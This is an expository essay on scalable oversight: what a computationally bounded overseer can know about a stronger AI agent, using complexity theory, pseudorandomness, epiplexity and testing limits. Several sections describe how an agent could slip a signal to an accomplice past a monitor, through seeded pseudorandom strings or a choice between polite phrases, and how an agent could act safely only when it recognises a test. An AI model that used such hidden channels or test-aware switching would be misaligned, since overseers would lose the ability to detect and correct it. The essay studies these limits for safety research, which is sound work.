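# What a computationally bounded overseer can justifiably believe about a stronger agent

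## The overseer's position and the terms needed to describe it

A computationally bounded overseer is a person, a program or a combination of the two that must judge another system without enough computing power to check it fully. The problem arises in AI safety, where people rely on systems that produce proofs, programs and plans faster than anyone can review them. The tools for studying it are older. Complexity theory studies which problems can be solved with limited computation, cryptography relies on problems that seem to require more, and logic describes what follows from a set of assumptions, whether or not anyone has worked it out.

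AI researchers call the practical side of this problem "scalable oversight". *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) describes it as the question of how a weak verifier can check the outputs of computations by more powerful AI systems. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) defines it more broadly, as any reliable supervision or evaluation of a model whose task exceeds a human judge's abilities.

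In the simplest version, an overseer with a limited budget of computation judges an agent that can carry out computations the overseer cannot. The overseer may see the agent's outputs, past record, explanations or internal code, and must decide what to believe about the agent. The overseer wants a safety guarantee, which is a statement that bounds the chance or size of harm, along with the assumptions under which it holds. The open question is which guarantees the overseer can still have when it cannot compute what the agent computes.

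Much depends on whether the overseer can write down the computation in question. In the model of *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), the verifier has a full description of the computation but is too weak to run it, so the right answer is fixed even though the verifier does not know it. The paper lists among its open problems the harder case where the verifier lacks even the description. People are in that position when they train an AI system to do something they do not know how to do themselves.

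### Predicting a stronger player

The standard example of a gap in ability comes from chess, where IBM's program Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in the 1990s. A spectator who could predict Deep Blue's exact move in any position could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves, so a weaker player cannot have this ability. The entry *Vinge's Principle* in Arbital, an online encyclopedia that covers AI alignment, generalises this to all domains too complicated for perfect play, where less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, credit the name to a 2013 paper by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, who named it after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Vinge had tried to write a story about a human with amplified intelligence,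 but his editor rejected it on the ground that nobody could write such a story.

A weaker player who knows how strong Deep Blue is can still predict that it will win. As the player grows more confident in the program's strength, they become more certain of the result and less certain of its next move. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* names this combination and uses a thought experiment to make it more precise.

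A human playing chess against Deep Blue could assign a probability to each of its possible moves on every turn. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated if, among moves given probability p, a fraction p are played. Even an ignorant forecaster can achieve this by giving every legal move the same probability, such as 5% each when there are 20. A second program, RandomBlue, could pick its moves at random using the probabilities the human assigned to Deep Blue. The human's forecast of the next move would then be the same for both programs on every turn, yet the human would expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

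The human should also draw opposite conclusions from a surprising move, depending on the opponent. When RandomBlue makes a move the human thought unlikely, its random draw has probably produced a blunder. When Deep Blue does so, its search rated that move above every alternative, including the one the human considered best, so the human should expect to lose sooner. Even a calibrated forecast of an agent's outputs therefore leaves out much of what an overseer can reasonably believe about their effects. For the same reason, an alarm for unusual actions cannot by itself distinguish a brilliant move from a bad one.

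The prediction that Deep Blue will win depends on knowing that it selects moves that lead to wins. Its programmers knew this because they had built the search and the rule for ranking positions. Predicting an outcome from a program's strength requires knowing its goal. An observer who knows that a program is extremely strong, but not whether its designers set it to win or to lose, can expect a lopsided game but cannot predict the winner.

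Arbital allows for some inference without that knowledge. People who found an alien machine with superconducting cables could guess that the cables carried power efficiently, without any idea of the machine's purpose. They could also look for a compact description of what the machine had brought about so far and, if one fitted, treat it as the machine's probable goal. Both inferences are reasonable, but weaker than what the programmers of Deep Blue had. Efficient cables would serve a harmful purpose as well as a harmless one, and a goal inferred from past results is reliable only to the extent that future situations resemble past ones.

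The principle can fail in a domain as simple and closed as noughts and crosses, where the weaker party may already know the best play, and then no stronger play exists. A commenter on Arbital also objected that a person could predict every move Deep Blue makes by executing its program by hand on paper. That is correct, but the commenter conceded that it would take an unfeasible amount of time. An overseer with Deep Blue's code has all the information needed to determine the next move but not the time to work it out. An agent that must approve a more capable successor is under the same constraint, and Soares and Fallenstein call its reasoning about that successor Vingean reflection.

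### When the overseer is the stronger party

*Informed oversight*, written by Jessica Taylor as jessicat in 2016, argues that the difficulty remains even when the overseer is more capable than the agent, because the agent "may think thoughts" while choosing its output that the overseer does not. In one of her examples, a weak agent finds one of the many solutions to a Sudoku puzzle and hands over only part of the grid. The overseer must say whether those entries belong to some complete solution. A strong overseer can solve the puzzle too, but without the rest of the agent's grid it will probably find a different solution, which does not show whether the agent's entries can be completed.

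The gap that matters is between what the agent computed on this occasion and what the overseer can reconstruct, and the agent's general ability is a poor guide to that gap. Taylor posed the problem for an overseer who hands out rewards, since an overseer who cannot tell good outputs from bad ones cannot reward the good ones. She considered letting the overseer watch the agent's reasoning as well as its output, but noted that the overseer must then understand something about how the agent's mind is built.

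An unsigned comment under Arbital's *Informed oversight*, a copy of Taylor's text, distinguishes two of her examples. In the Sudoku example, the agent can justify its answer by showing the whole grid. In another, which asks for pictures that contain no hidden message, a short proof can show that a picture is bad by exhibiting the message, but no short proof shows that a picture is good. Complexity theory has names for these two situations.

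### Terms from complexity theory

Complexity theorists measure a computation by how its number of steps grows with the size of the input, n, usually in bits. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if it takes at most a constant times a fixed power of n steps on every input. Schoolbook multiplication of two n-digit numbers runs in polynomial time, since it takes about n² steps. Trying every n-bit password takes 2ⁿ steps, which grows faster than any polynomial. When n = 100, the multiplication takes about ten thousand steps and the password search takes about 10³⁰. Below, "efficient" always means polynomial time, and efficient algorithms may make random choices.

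The definition applies directly to AI agents. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) calls an agent's policy, the rule that maps its context to its next action, polynomial-time if a computer can evaluate it in time polynomial in the number of bits in the context. The definition is still an idealisation. An algorithm that takes n⁵⁰ steps counts as efficient but is useless in practice, and theorems about how running time grows do not set exact limits for one machine of fixed size.

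NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short certificate that an efficient checker can verify. "Can someone complete this Sudoku grid?" (for grids of any size) is in NP because a completed grid is such a certificate. coNP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "no" has such a certificate. "Is this grid impossible to complete?" is in coNP because a completed grid shows that the answer is no.

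If the agent makes a claim of the NP kind, it can supply the certificate, and the overseer needs only the time to check it. Many safety claims, however, are of the coNP kind, such as "No input of length n makes this efficient program produce a forbidden output." One bad input refutes this claim, but one may exist even if the overseer has not found it. Most complexity theorists expect that some true claims of this form have no short certificates, though nobody has proved it.

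### Terms from cryptography

A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to reverse. More exactly, an efficient algorithm can compute f(x) from x, but every efficient algorithm given f(x) for a random x has only a negligible chance of finding any input that f maps to the same value. "Negligible" means smaller than 1/nᶜ for every fixed c once n, the length of x, is large enough; 2⁻ⁿ is an example. The classic candidate is multiplication of two large random primes, which is fast, while recovering the primes from their product appears to take far longer. Taylor uses SHA-256, a common hash function, as a practical stand-in.

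The next terms concern telling things apart. A distinguisher D is an efficient test that receives a sample from one of two sources, X or Y, and either accepts (outputs 1) or rejects. Its advantage is the gap between its acceptance rates:

|Pr[D(x) = 1] − Pr[D(y) = 1]|, with x from X and y from Y.

Let X produce uniformly random n-bit strings, and let Y produce uniformly random n-bit strings with an even number of 1s. A test that accepts whenever the number of 1s is even accepts every string from Y and half of those from X, so its advantage is 1/2. A test that ignores the last bit has advantage 0, because the first n − 1 bits have the same distribution under both sources. A test may therefore fail to find a difference because of what it checks, even when the sources differ.

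Two sources are computationally indistinguishable if every efficient distinguisher has only a negligible advantage in telling them apart. For example, encryptions of the bit 0 and encryptions of the bit 1 under a secure public-key cipher are entirely different, but no efficient test can tell them apart. A computer with unlimited time could do so by encrypting both bits with every possible choice of the cipher's internal randomness and checking which bit yields the given ciphertext.

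A pseudorandom generator is an efficient deterministic rule that stretches a short random seed into a longer string that is computationally indistinguishable from uniformly random data, meaning that it passes every efficient test for randomness. Copying the seed and appending a bit to make the number of 1s even stretches the seed but fails this requirement, because a test can check whether the number of 1s is even. A generator might produce a million bits from a 128-bit seed. At most 2¹²⁸ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible strings can then appear, so the output is far from random in the literal sense. Yet a computationally bounded overseer who sees only the million bits cannot tell whether the agent flipped coins or followed a rule with a hidden seed. Johan Håstad, Russell Impagliazzo, Leonid Levin and Michael Luby proved that one can build such a generator from any one-way function. The converse also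 holds, so pseudorandom generators exist exactly when one-way functions do.

### The assumptions underneath

Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. Their existence would settle the P versus NP problem, which is whether a computer that can quickly check a proposed solution to a problem can always find a solution quickly too (Maier, 2026, *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*). If so, an efficient algorithm could reverse any efficiently computable function one bit at a time, by repeatedly testing whether some valid input begins with the bits found so far. The problem dates from 1971 and was still open in late November 2026. Even a proof that P and NP differ would not be enough for cryptography, because it would show only that some instances of some problems are hard, while a one-way function must be hard to reverse on random instances.

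Such assumptions can fail. The exponential time hypothesis held that finding true-or-false values for n variables that satisfy a list of constraints, each on at most three variables, takes at least 2 to the power of cn steps, for some fixed c above zero. In late October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both posted proofs that it is false. Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass followed in November with a simpler, self-contained proof of 18 pages. One-way functions could still exist, because a running time can fall below every such exponential and still exceed every polynomial. But much research had relied on the hypothesis. The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%, then raised it to 96% after AI systems proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP (Aaronson, 2026, *I’ve been drinking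 wine in my kitchen*).

Practical cryptography is under pressure too. In June 2026, *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a post on the Computational Complexity blog, still described a world with most of the benefits of P = NP in which "our cryptographic codes remain unbreakable". On December 2, three US cybersecurity bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems in use. The bodies judged that these "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (quoted in Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). Days earlier, Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, had reported rumours of results too dangerous to publish. Whether or not the rumours are true, they point to a real weakness in the usual evidence for a hardness assumption. That evidence is that nobody has published a way around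 the assumption, but someone could find one and not publish it.

Hardness assumptions can both limit and protect an overseer. Some theorems use them to show that the overseer cannot detect a certain kind of misbehaviour, since detection would amount to breaking a cipher. Some safeguards also use them to show that the agent cannot cheat, since cheating would amount to the same thing. If a publicly known algorithm is fast enough to refute an assumption, the obstacle and the safeguard can both disappear. If only the agent knows such an algorithm, the overseer loses the safeguard and is no better at detection than before.

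### Empirical and logical uncertainty

An overseer with an agent's complete code and its next input has logical uncertainty about what the agent will do. The answer follows from what the overseer already knows, but the overseer has not had time to work it out. Soares and Fallenstein distinguish this from empirical uncertainty using a black box with one input chute and two output chutes. Inside, a Rube Goldberg machine takes a ball and drops it into one of the outputs. Someone who does not know which machine is in the box has empirical uncertainty, which looking inside would reduce. Someone who knows exactly which machine it is, but finds it too complex to trace, has logical uncertainty.

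Ordinary probability theory cannot describe that position. Its rules require that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A, so anything that follows from what is known for certain must have probability 1. A reasoner who knows a deterministic program and its input must therefore assign probability 1 to the actual output, however long the program would take to run. A reasoner who meets this requirement is called logically omniscient. If such a reasoner had Deep Blue's code, the puzzle of RandomBlue would not arise, because the reasoner would assign probability 1 to Deep Blue's actual move each time and RandomBlue would play exactly like Deep Blue.

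If an overseer starts with rough probabilities and corrects them whenever a new proof turns up, the probabilities can swing back and forth instead of settling. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) explain why in *Embedded Agency*. By an extension of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, no computable assignment of probabilities is consistent with all the consequences of a sufficiently rich theory, so the starting point contains no correct hypothesis for the evidence to favour. The traditional defence of the probability rules also fails. It says that a reasoner who follows them is safe from a Dutch book, a set of bets that together guarantee a loss, but someone who has worked out consequences that the reasoner has not reached can always construct one. Demski and Garrabrant describe a weaker requirement, which counts only bets based on what a bettor can compute quickly. It is one of the ideas behind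 logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical claims.

### Four standards for justified belief

An overseer who cannot be logically omniscient needs some other standard for when a belief is justified. Four are in use:

- No efficient test refutes the belief: every distinguisher that the overseer could afford to run gives practically the same results as it would if the belief were true.
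- No efficient bettor profits from it: nobody with a limited budget of computation can keep winning money from an overseer who bets at the stated probabilities.
- A checked proof supports it: someone, possibly the agent, has supplied an argument, and the overseer has verified enough of it to make an error very unlikely.
- A structural explanation supports it: the overseer can account for the agent's behaviour from the way its parts work, without relying on samples of that behaviour.

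The Alignment Research Center (ARC) interprets the structural standard strictly. Its researchers want an explanation that never takes input-output behaviour as given, whether of the whole model, its components or complicated objects derived from them.

A belief can meet some of the standards and fail others. Suppose an agent used a pseudorandom generator to produce a million bits, and the overseer believes they came from fair coin flips. No efficient test will refute the belief, and no efficient bettor will profit from an overseer who offers even odds on each bit in turn. But the belief is false, so no correct proof could support it, and an overseer who traced the bits back through the agent's workings would find the seed.

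## What an overseer can and cannot learn from an agent's outputs

An overseer that trains an agent by rewarding its outputs can reinforce only the differences it can detect. *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), a talk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, illustrates this with a system that learns to write stories. The system might plagiarise, and catching it could mean searching a much larger pool of texts than the system copied from. It might also hide a message in the story, which could take polynomial time to embed but exponential time to find. The talk calls this difficulty the informed oversight problem, a name it takes from Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI.

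According to Taylor, the problem would be solved if the overseer's score for an output were an estimate of the output's true value that the agent could not predictably improve on. An agent that maximises such a score also maximises the true value, as far as the agent can tell. If the agent knows of a flaw that the overseer will miss, as it may with the partial Sudoku, maximising the score is no longer the same as maximising the true value.

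Two further examples involve only computing a one-way function O, such as SHA-256. In both, 111x means three 1s followed by a string x. In the first example, the overseer wants a string of the form O(111x). The agent can easily make one by picking an x. The overseer cannot recognise the string on its own, but as with Sudoku, the agent can prove that it is correct by revealing x. In the second example, the overseer wants a string that is not O(111x) for any short x. The agent is supposed to pick a string at random, but it has nothing to reveal that would prove it did so. If it instead picked a random x and returned O(111x), the overseer could not tell the difference.

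The restriction to short x matters because SHA-256 produces only 256 bits. If x could have any length, almost every 256-bit string would probably be forbidden. If x has exactly 128 bits, at most one string in 2¹²⁸ is forbidden, so a randomly chosen string is almost certainly safe.

The second example needs the assumption that forbidden strings look random to every efficient test, which is stronger than assuming a one-way function. Given any one-way function f, one can build another that copies the first three bits of its input and applies f to the rest. The new function is as hard to reverse as f, but every forbidden string now begins with 111. An overseer who rejects all strings beginning with 111 excludes every forbidden output and loses only one random string in eight.

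### Why no bounded reward favours the safe source

A pseudorandom generator supplies that assumption. Let G stretch 128 random bits to 256. A safe agent flips 256 fair coins and outputs the result. An unsafe agent picks a random 128-bit seed s and outputs G(s), perhaps as a signal to an accomplice who knows the seed. Again at most one string in 2¹²⁸ is an output of G, so an overseer with unlimited time could almost always tell the two agents apart by trying every seed. Suppose, however, that no test a computationally bounded overseer can run has an advantage above some small number ε in distinguishing them.

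The overseer now gives each output y a reward R(y) between 0 and 1, using any rule it can afford to compute. This rule can be turned into a distinguisher: compute R(y), then accept with probability R(y). The distinguisher's acceptance rate on a source equals the average reward on that source. Therefore

|E[R(y)], y from coin flips − E[R(y)], y from G| = the distinguisher's advantage ≤ ε.

No reward rule of this kind can make the safe agent's average reward exceed the unsafe agent's by more than ε. If ε is 2⁻⁴⁰ and the safe agent's effort in flipping real coins, measured in the same units as reward, is greater than that, the unsafe agent does better on average once effort is subtracted.

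Judging many outputs together increases the overseer's advantage at most in proportion to their number. If the safe outputs in a batch of m are replaced one at a time with unsafe ones, the overseer can distinguish the batches before and after each replacement with an advantage of at most ε. Its advantage in distinguishing the fully safe batch from the fully unsafe one is therefore at most mε, provided it has enough computation to run its test on the whole batch. With ε at 2⁻⁴⁰, an advantage of one half would require at least 2³⁹ outputs, about 550 billion.

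The derivation relies on the reward having a limited range, and *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* proposes removing that limit. The overseer uses a method that detects forbidden actions with some nonzero probability, however small, and sets a penalty inversely proportional to that probability. Against G, the overseer could guess a seed at random and compare its output with the agent's string. The guess exposes an unsafe output with probability at least 2⁻¹²⁸, so a penalty of 2¹²⁹ gives the unsafe agent an expected loss of at least 2, which outweighs a reward of 1. If the agent flips coins instead, the expected penalty is only 2⁻¹²⁷. However, an agent that learns by trial and error would almost certainly never experience the penalty, because catching a single violation would take about 10³⁸ attempts. The scheme could influence only an agent that knows of the penalty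 and reasons about it, and the overseer would also need a way to impose a loss of that size.

In most real tasks the overseer catches only some bad outputs, and training removes the errors the overseer catches and leaves the rest. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) predicts that when AI agents do safety research, optimisation pressure will concentrate their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to notice. A falling rate of detected errors is therefore weak evidence that the total error rate is falling.

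### Properties that carry over

The same calculation can also protect the overseer. Suppose an efficient test checks whether an output has some property, and random strings have it with probability p. Outputs of G must then have it with a probability within ε of p, since otherwise the test would distinguish them from random strings with an advantage greater than ε. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of quicksort, a sorting algorithm that can use random choices. Quicksort must run nearly as fast with pseudorandom choices as with truly random ones, because otherwise anyone could detect the generator by timing the sort.

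This lets an overseer transfer a safety guarantee from a source it understands to one it does not. Suppose an engineer has proved that a random 256-bit string crashes a certain controller with probability at most 2⁻⁶⁰, and that running the controller takes little compute. Strings from G then crash it with probability at most 2⁻⁶⁰ + ε. The overseer does not have to know where a string came from, or even run the controller, because the argument requires only that a test for crashes exists within the budget. The new guarantee is weaker, and if ε is 2⁻⁴⁰, the bound is about a million times looser.

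Whether a safety property of random strings carries over to the outputs of a pseudorandom generator G depends on whether an efficient procedure could detect harm from the output. "This program deletes no files in its first million steps" qualifies, since someone can run the program on a copy of the machine, but "This string is not an output of G" does not. Forbidding outputs of G can still matter, because they are equivalent to random strings only for efficient processes without the seed. An accomplice who has the seed, or the agent itself later, can recognise the string and act on it. Any test for harm would have to include what the seed-holder does, which the overseer cannot compute. A guarantee about random strings therefore carries over only if nothing else in the surroundings depends on the seed.

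The time span also limits what an overseer can verify. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) shows that a verifier can efficiently check the chance that an agent in a given environment triggers a catastrophic behaviour within a finite number of steps, but that no oversight protocol of finite power can certify safety over an unlimited horizon. Even the efficient check requires an environment the verifier can simulate and a catastrophe it can recognise. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) shows that recognition can fail because, under cryptographic assumptions, harmfulness can be a property that no efficient filter can test.

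More computing power does not help an overseer that looks at the wrong features. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) describes an evaluator by how it partitions outputs into cells, treating all outputs in a cell alike. A monitor that reads one output at a time misses exactly those covert encodings that leave the frequency of each cell unchanged. For example, if a monitor records only whether a message is polite, an agent can encode information in its choice between two polite phrases. To address this, the paper proposes making the partition finer or adding a channel that the evaluated system does not control.

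### Seeing the reasoning as well as the action

Christiano proposes to address the informed oversight problem by letting the overseer see the agent's reasoning along with its action. In the example with G, a full record of the computation would contain the seed s. The overseer could then compute G(s), find that it matches the output and withhold the reward. The gap in average reward would rise from at most ε to almost 1. This is consistent with the earlier bound, which covers only rules based on the output alone.

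The record helps only if the overseer can find the seed in it. A neural network's record is a long list of multiplications and additions, and the seed and the steps of G may not be labelled. Taylor raised this objection and wanted a solution that needed only weak assumptions about how the agent's mind is built.

MIRI asks whether training could instead make the agent output a report that helps the overseer evaluate the action. Such a report is another output whose contents the agent chooses. This is harmless when the overseer can check the report, as with a completed Sudoku grid. In the example with G, an unsafe agent can report that it flipped coins, and no short proof distinguishes that report from an honest one.

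The overseer could also refuse every action whose rationale it does not understand. It would then lose the actions that work for reasons too complicated for it to follow, which may be much of what a stronger agent has to offer. It could still approve harmful actions, since a plan can look fully explained and yet have an effect that only the agent foresees. Some of what an agent knows may not take the form of an argument. For example, an agent trained on millions of network attacks may recognise a dangerous pattern without having any chain of reasoning to show. Whether an overseer can come to know everything the agent knows is a question for the theory of deference.

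Taylor also considered making the agent generate its string in a provably random way. For example, the agent could commit to a string, and the overseer could then flip 256 coins of its own and reverse each bit whose coin lands heads. The result is uniformly random whatever the agent chose. But she doubted that the idea would generalise to very different problems. It works here because the task calls for a random string, whereas random changes to the design of a bridge would ruin it.

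### Capability relative to an evaluator

If randomness depends on who is looking, the same may be true of ability. Murty, Paradise and Sharma (2023), in *Pseudointelligence*, replace the uniform distribution with a capability μ, which gives a distribution of acceptable responses for every query. An evaluator e questions a black box over several rounds, choosing each query in light of the earlier answers, and then accepts or rejects it. For a model g, the evaluator's power to tell the model from the real capability is

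dist(g, μ) = |Pr[e accepts g] − Pr[e accepts μ]|.

Murty and colleagues regard intelligence as the ability to learn capabilities, so their definition compares two learners, one that learns a model from samples of μ and one that learns an evaluator from separate samples of μ. The first learner is pseudointelligent with respect to the second if, for every capability in a given class, the distance is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Under this definition, a claim that a model can do something is incomplete unless the evaluator is specified.

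The verdict can change when the evaluator gets more samples, a richer set of possible tests or more computing power. Murty and colleagues therefore argue that developers who spend more on a model should also spend more on evaluating it. A fixed benchmark is a weak evaluator because it only checks whether the response to a stored question matches the stored answer, so a model that has learned a simple shortcut to the right labels will pass.

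Murty and colleagues also ask whether a model can evaluate itself. In the simplest construction, the evaluator asks the black box a yes-or-no question and accepts the response if it matches the model's own answer. A deterministic model always passes a test built from itself, even on questions it gets wrong. If it is wrong on a tenth of the questions, the same evaluator would reject correct answers a tenth of the time, so a comparison with μ would expose the errors. But an overseer who could make that comparison would have little need for the model's self-evaluation. They conclude that an evaluator derived directly from the trained model cannot support a claim of intelligence, though it may serve other purposes.

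To use the definition for safety, an overseer could let μ be the behaviour of an agent known to be safe. If no evaluator in some class could distinguish a model from μ, the model would share with μ, up to ε, every property those evaluators can test. But this requires samples of μ, and there are none for tasks that no trusted party can perform. Murty and colleagues prove no bounds on how many samples an evaluator needs compared with the model. They also caution that the way a model is used in the world may not match the class of evaluators it faced. Any test before deployment has this problem.

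### How much a bounded observer can learn from data

Indistinguishability settles whether a test can separate two sources, but not how much an observer can learn from either. Finzi and colleagues measure this by asking for the shortest description of the data that an observer with a given time limit could use. Let X be a random n-bit string, such as an agent's output, and T a time limit. A candidate program P must be able to draw samples and to compute the probability P(x) of any string, both within T steps. Its total cost is its own length plus the average number of bits needed to encode X with its help:

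|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

Let P* be the program with the lowest total. Its length |P*| is the epiplexity of X (short for "epistemic complexity"), which measures how much structure the observer can extract. The second term, E[log₂ 1/P*(X)], is the time-bounded entropy, which measures how much remains unpredictable to that observer. Coin flips have high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, because a very short program describes them as well as any program can. A string that alternates between 0 and 1 has low epiplexity and low time-bounded entropy.

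Pseudorandom strings have almost the same time-bounded entropy as coin flips. If G stretches k bits to n, the ordinary entropy of its output is at most k, but Finzi and colleagues prove that its time-bounded entropy for polynomial-time observers exceeds n − 2 − nε. To see why, suppose some efficient program P gave the outputs of G unusually high probabilities. Checking whether P(x) is at least 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁻ᵗ⁾ would then be an efficient test. Since probabilities add up to 1, at most 2ⁿ⁻ᵗ strings can pass it, so a random string passes with probability at most 2⁻ᵗ. Efficient tests can distinguish G's outputs from random strings by at most ε, so an output of G passes with probability at most 2⁻ᵗ + ε. Adding these limits over all t from 1 to n shows that using P to encode G's outputs saves at most about 1 + nε of the n bits on average. For the generator with 128-bit seeds, the entropy would be at least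 about 254 bits for an observer within the assumed budget and at most 128 for an unlimited one.

*Informed oversight through an entropy-maximization objective* suggests rewarding the agent for the entropy of its outputs, but this also fails to solve informed oversight. The safe agent's coin flips have 256 bits of entropy and the outputs of G have at most 128, so a correctly measured bonus would strongly favour the safe agent. A commenter replied that the overseer would have to train a second model to estimate how probable each output is, and that this model could not tell good actions from bad ones either. The bound by Finzi and colleagues quantifies this objection, since any estimate the overseer can feasibly compute gives both agents nearly the same bonus.

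The proposer next suggested having the agent state a probability for each bit before a coin decides it, so that the entropy is recorded. This restricts the agent to computations that can be reconstructed from their output, unless it may also leave intermediate results behind. The proposer suggested penalizing the agent for leaving these results but conceded that this would fail for the one-way function example. The commenter also pointed out that good plans may be tightly constrained while plans with one subtle bug vary widely, in which case a bonus for entropy would favour the flawed plans.

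Finzi and colleagues describe the gap between k and n as information created by computation. A deterministic function cannot increase entropy in ordinary information theory, but it can increase time-bounded entropy, and passing k random bits through G raises it by about n − k. The seed still determines everything, so the claim is about what a limited observer can predict. If Y comes from X through a one-way permutation, a one-way function that only rearranges the set of n-bit strings, then such an observer needs more bits to predict Y and then X than to predict X and then Y. An overseer who works backwards from an agent's output to its cause is predicting in the order that takes more bits.

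No one can search all programs for P*, so Finzi and colleagues train neural networks instead. Their quick estimate of epiplexity is the area between the curve of prediction error during training and its final level. A large, prolonged fall in error means the network is learning a lot of structure. A stricter method counts the bits needed to guide one network towards another, but is typically two to ten times slower. The two methods often rank datasets similarly.

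In one experiment, language models had to predict the output of cellular automata, which are rows of 0s and 1s where a fixed rule updates each cell based on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Given a random row of 64 cells, the models had to predict the row after 48 updates. They soon predicted rule 15 perfectly, made no progress on rule 30, and kept improving on rule 54 as training went on, which gave rule 54 the highest epiplexity of the three. The rules are equally short and take the same amount of compute to run, so a simple mechanism's outputs can look trivial, random or richly structured.

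In a second test, with four updates of rule 30, the networks were not given the first h cells of the starting row. They eventually learned to predict as well as possible without those cells, but the training compute required grew exponentially with h, which is consistent with trying all 2ʰ possibilities for the missing cells. An overseer may be able to compensate for a few missing bits of an agent's internal state, but cannot do so for a hundred.

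Finzi and colleagues also measured epiplexity in human data. For chess games, they placed the final board either before or after the list of moves. Putting the board first made the games harder to predict but raised their epiplexity. Networks trained on this order later did as well on chess puzzles as those trained on the other order, and were clearly better at judging which side was ahead. Among natural datasets under the same compute limit, web text had the most epiplexity, followed by chess and then small images. More than 99% of the information in the images was unpredictable detail.

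High epiplexity tells an overseer only that the outputs contain something to learn. Finzi and colleagues stress that what can be learned may be irrelevant to a particular task, and a dangerous trigger could take up only a few bits. Low epiplexity shows only that the networks found little structure in the outputs, and they would find equally little in fair coin flips or in the output of G.

More compute can also change how an observer describes the same data. Finzi and colleagues trained two kinds of network on many updates of rule 54. One predicted the final row directly and had to learn which patterns move along the row and how they collide. The other worked through the intermediate rows. Below a compute threshold, the direct network gave the shorter total description, and its epiplexity rose as it learned more patterns. Above it, the step-by-step network suddenly gave the shorter description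 with far less epiplexity, probably because it had learned the rule itself.

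## Limits of testing, and safeguards that do not depend on detection

The simplest way to judge an agent is to run it many times and count the failures. Suppose it fails with probability p on each use. The chance that n independent tests all pass is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. An overseer who has seen n tests pass without a failure can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n.

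After a million clean tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is three in a million, which allows about 3,000 failures in a billion uses. Lowering the bound to one failure in a billion uses would take about three billion clean tests, or three tests for every use. The bound also covers only failures that the overseer can recognise.

Estimating an agent's failure rate from tests assumes that the test inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs in use. Suppose an agent always fails on one type of request, and that type makes up one in ten million test inputs but one in a thousand real ones. The agent has a 90% chance of passing a million tests, and would then fail about a million times in a billion uses. The tests must also be independent, so a million variations on a few prompts provide much less evidence than a million separate draws.

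An agent that behaves differently when tested invalidates the bound in another way. More tests of the same kind cannot help, because the agent passes all of them.

### When an agent can recognise a test

Santos-Grueiro (2026) formalizes this problem in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*. An evaluation E can produce only a finite set of interaction histories. A hypothesis θ specifies how the agent would act in every possible history, including those that E never produces, and implies a probability distribution P_θ over the records that E can collect. The indistinguishability set of a hypothesis θ* contains every θ for which P_θ = P_θ*. Even an examiner with unlimited computing power could not use the records to distinguish between hypotheses in this set, whereas computational indistinguishability applies only to examiners with limited computing power.

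The theorem assumes that the evaluation covers finitely many histories, that the agent's behaviour may depend on a cue correlated with being tested, and that two hypotheses about the agent agree on every tested history but differ elsewhere. No test based on the evaluation can then tell the two hypotheses apart, because agents that act identically in every tested history produce identical records. The last assumption already contains most of this conclusion, and the theorem gives no estimate of how likely a real agent is to behave differently outside the tested histories. Santos-Grueiro presents the theorem as a conditional limit on what a passed test can establish.

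A simulation illustrates the effect. Agents cross a 10 × 10 grid containing deadly lava, and in the test layouts blue guardrails always mark the safe route. One agent always avoids lava, while a second avoids it only when it sees many guardrails and otherwise takes a risky shortcut. Over 100,000 test runs each, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In deployment, where guardrails appeared only half the time, the first agent failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.381%.

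The overseer can limit such switching by making tests resemble real use. Let R record whether the agent is being tested or deployed, with equal probability, and let Z be everything the agent observes. If V is the largest gap between the two settings in the probability of any behaviour, then

V ≤ √(2 · I(Z; R)),

where I(Z; R) is the information, in natural units, that Z carries about R. If the agent's observations reveal nothing about whether it is being tested, its behaviour cannot depend on that. The square root makes the bound demanding for rare failures, however. To guarantee that deployment adds at most one failure in a million, the overseer would have to keep the leaked information below 5 × 10⁻¹³ units. Few overseers could measure a leak that small, let alone prevent it.

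Santos-Grueiro also fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to print one label when its instructions announced an evaluation and another when they announced deployment. With the instructions used in training, it chose the right label for every new prompt. In 2,880 test cases with reworded instructions, it chose the right label only 15.9% of the time and printed neither label in two thirds of cases. The experiment shows that ordinary fine-tuning can produce a model that switches on a cue, but not that models learn to do so without being trained to. This model's switching depended on exact wording, so an overseer who rephrased the instructions would have noticed that something was wrong.

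### What no algorithm can check for every program

Rice's theorem, from 1953, limits what an overseer can learn by analysing an agent's code instead of sampling its behaviour. If a property depends only on what a program computes, not on how it is written, then no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property, unless all programs have it or none do.

No algorithm can decide for every program whether it eventually stops. It follows that no checker can decide for every program whether it ever prints a forbidden output. For any program M, one could write a second program that runs M with its output suppressed and then prints the forbidden output. The second program prints that output exactly when M stops, so such a checker would solve the halting problem.

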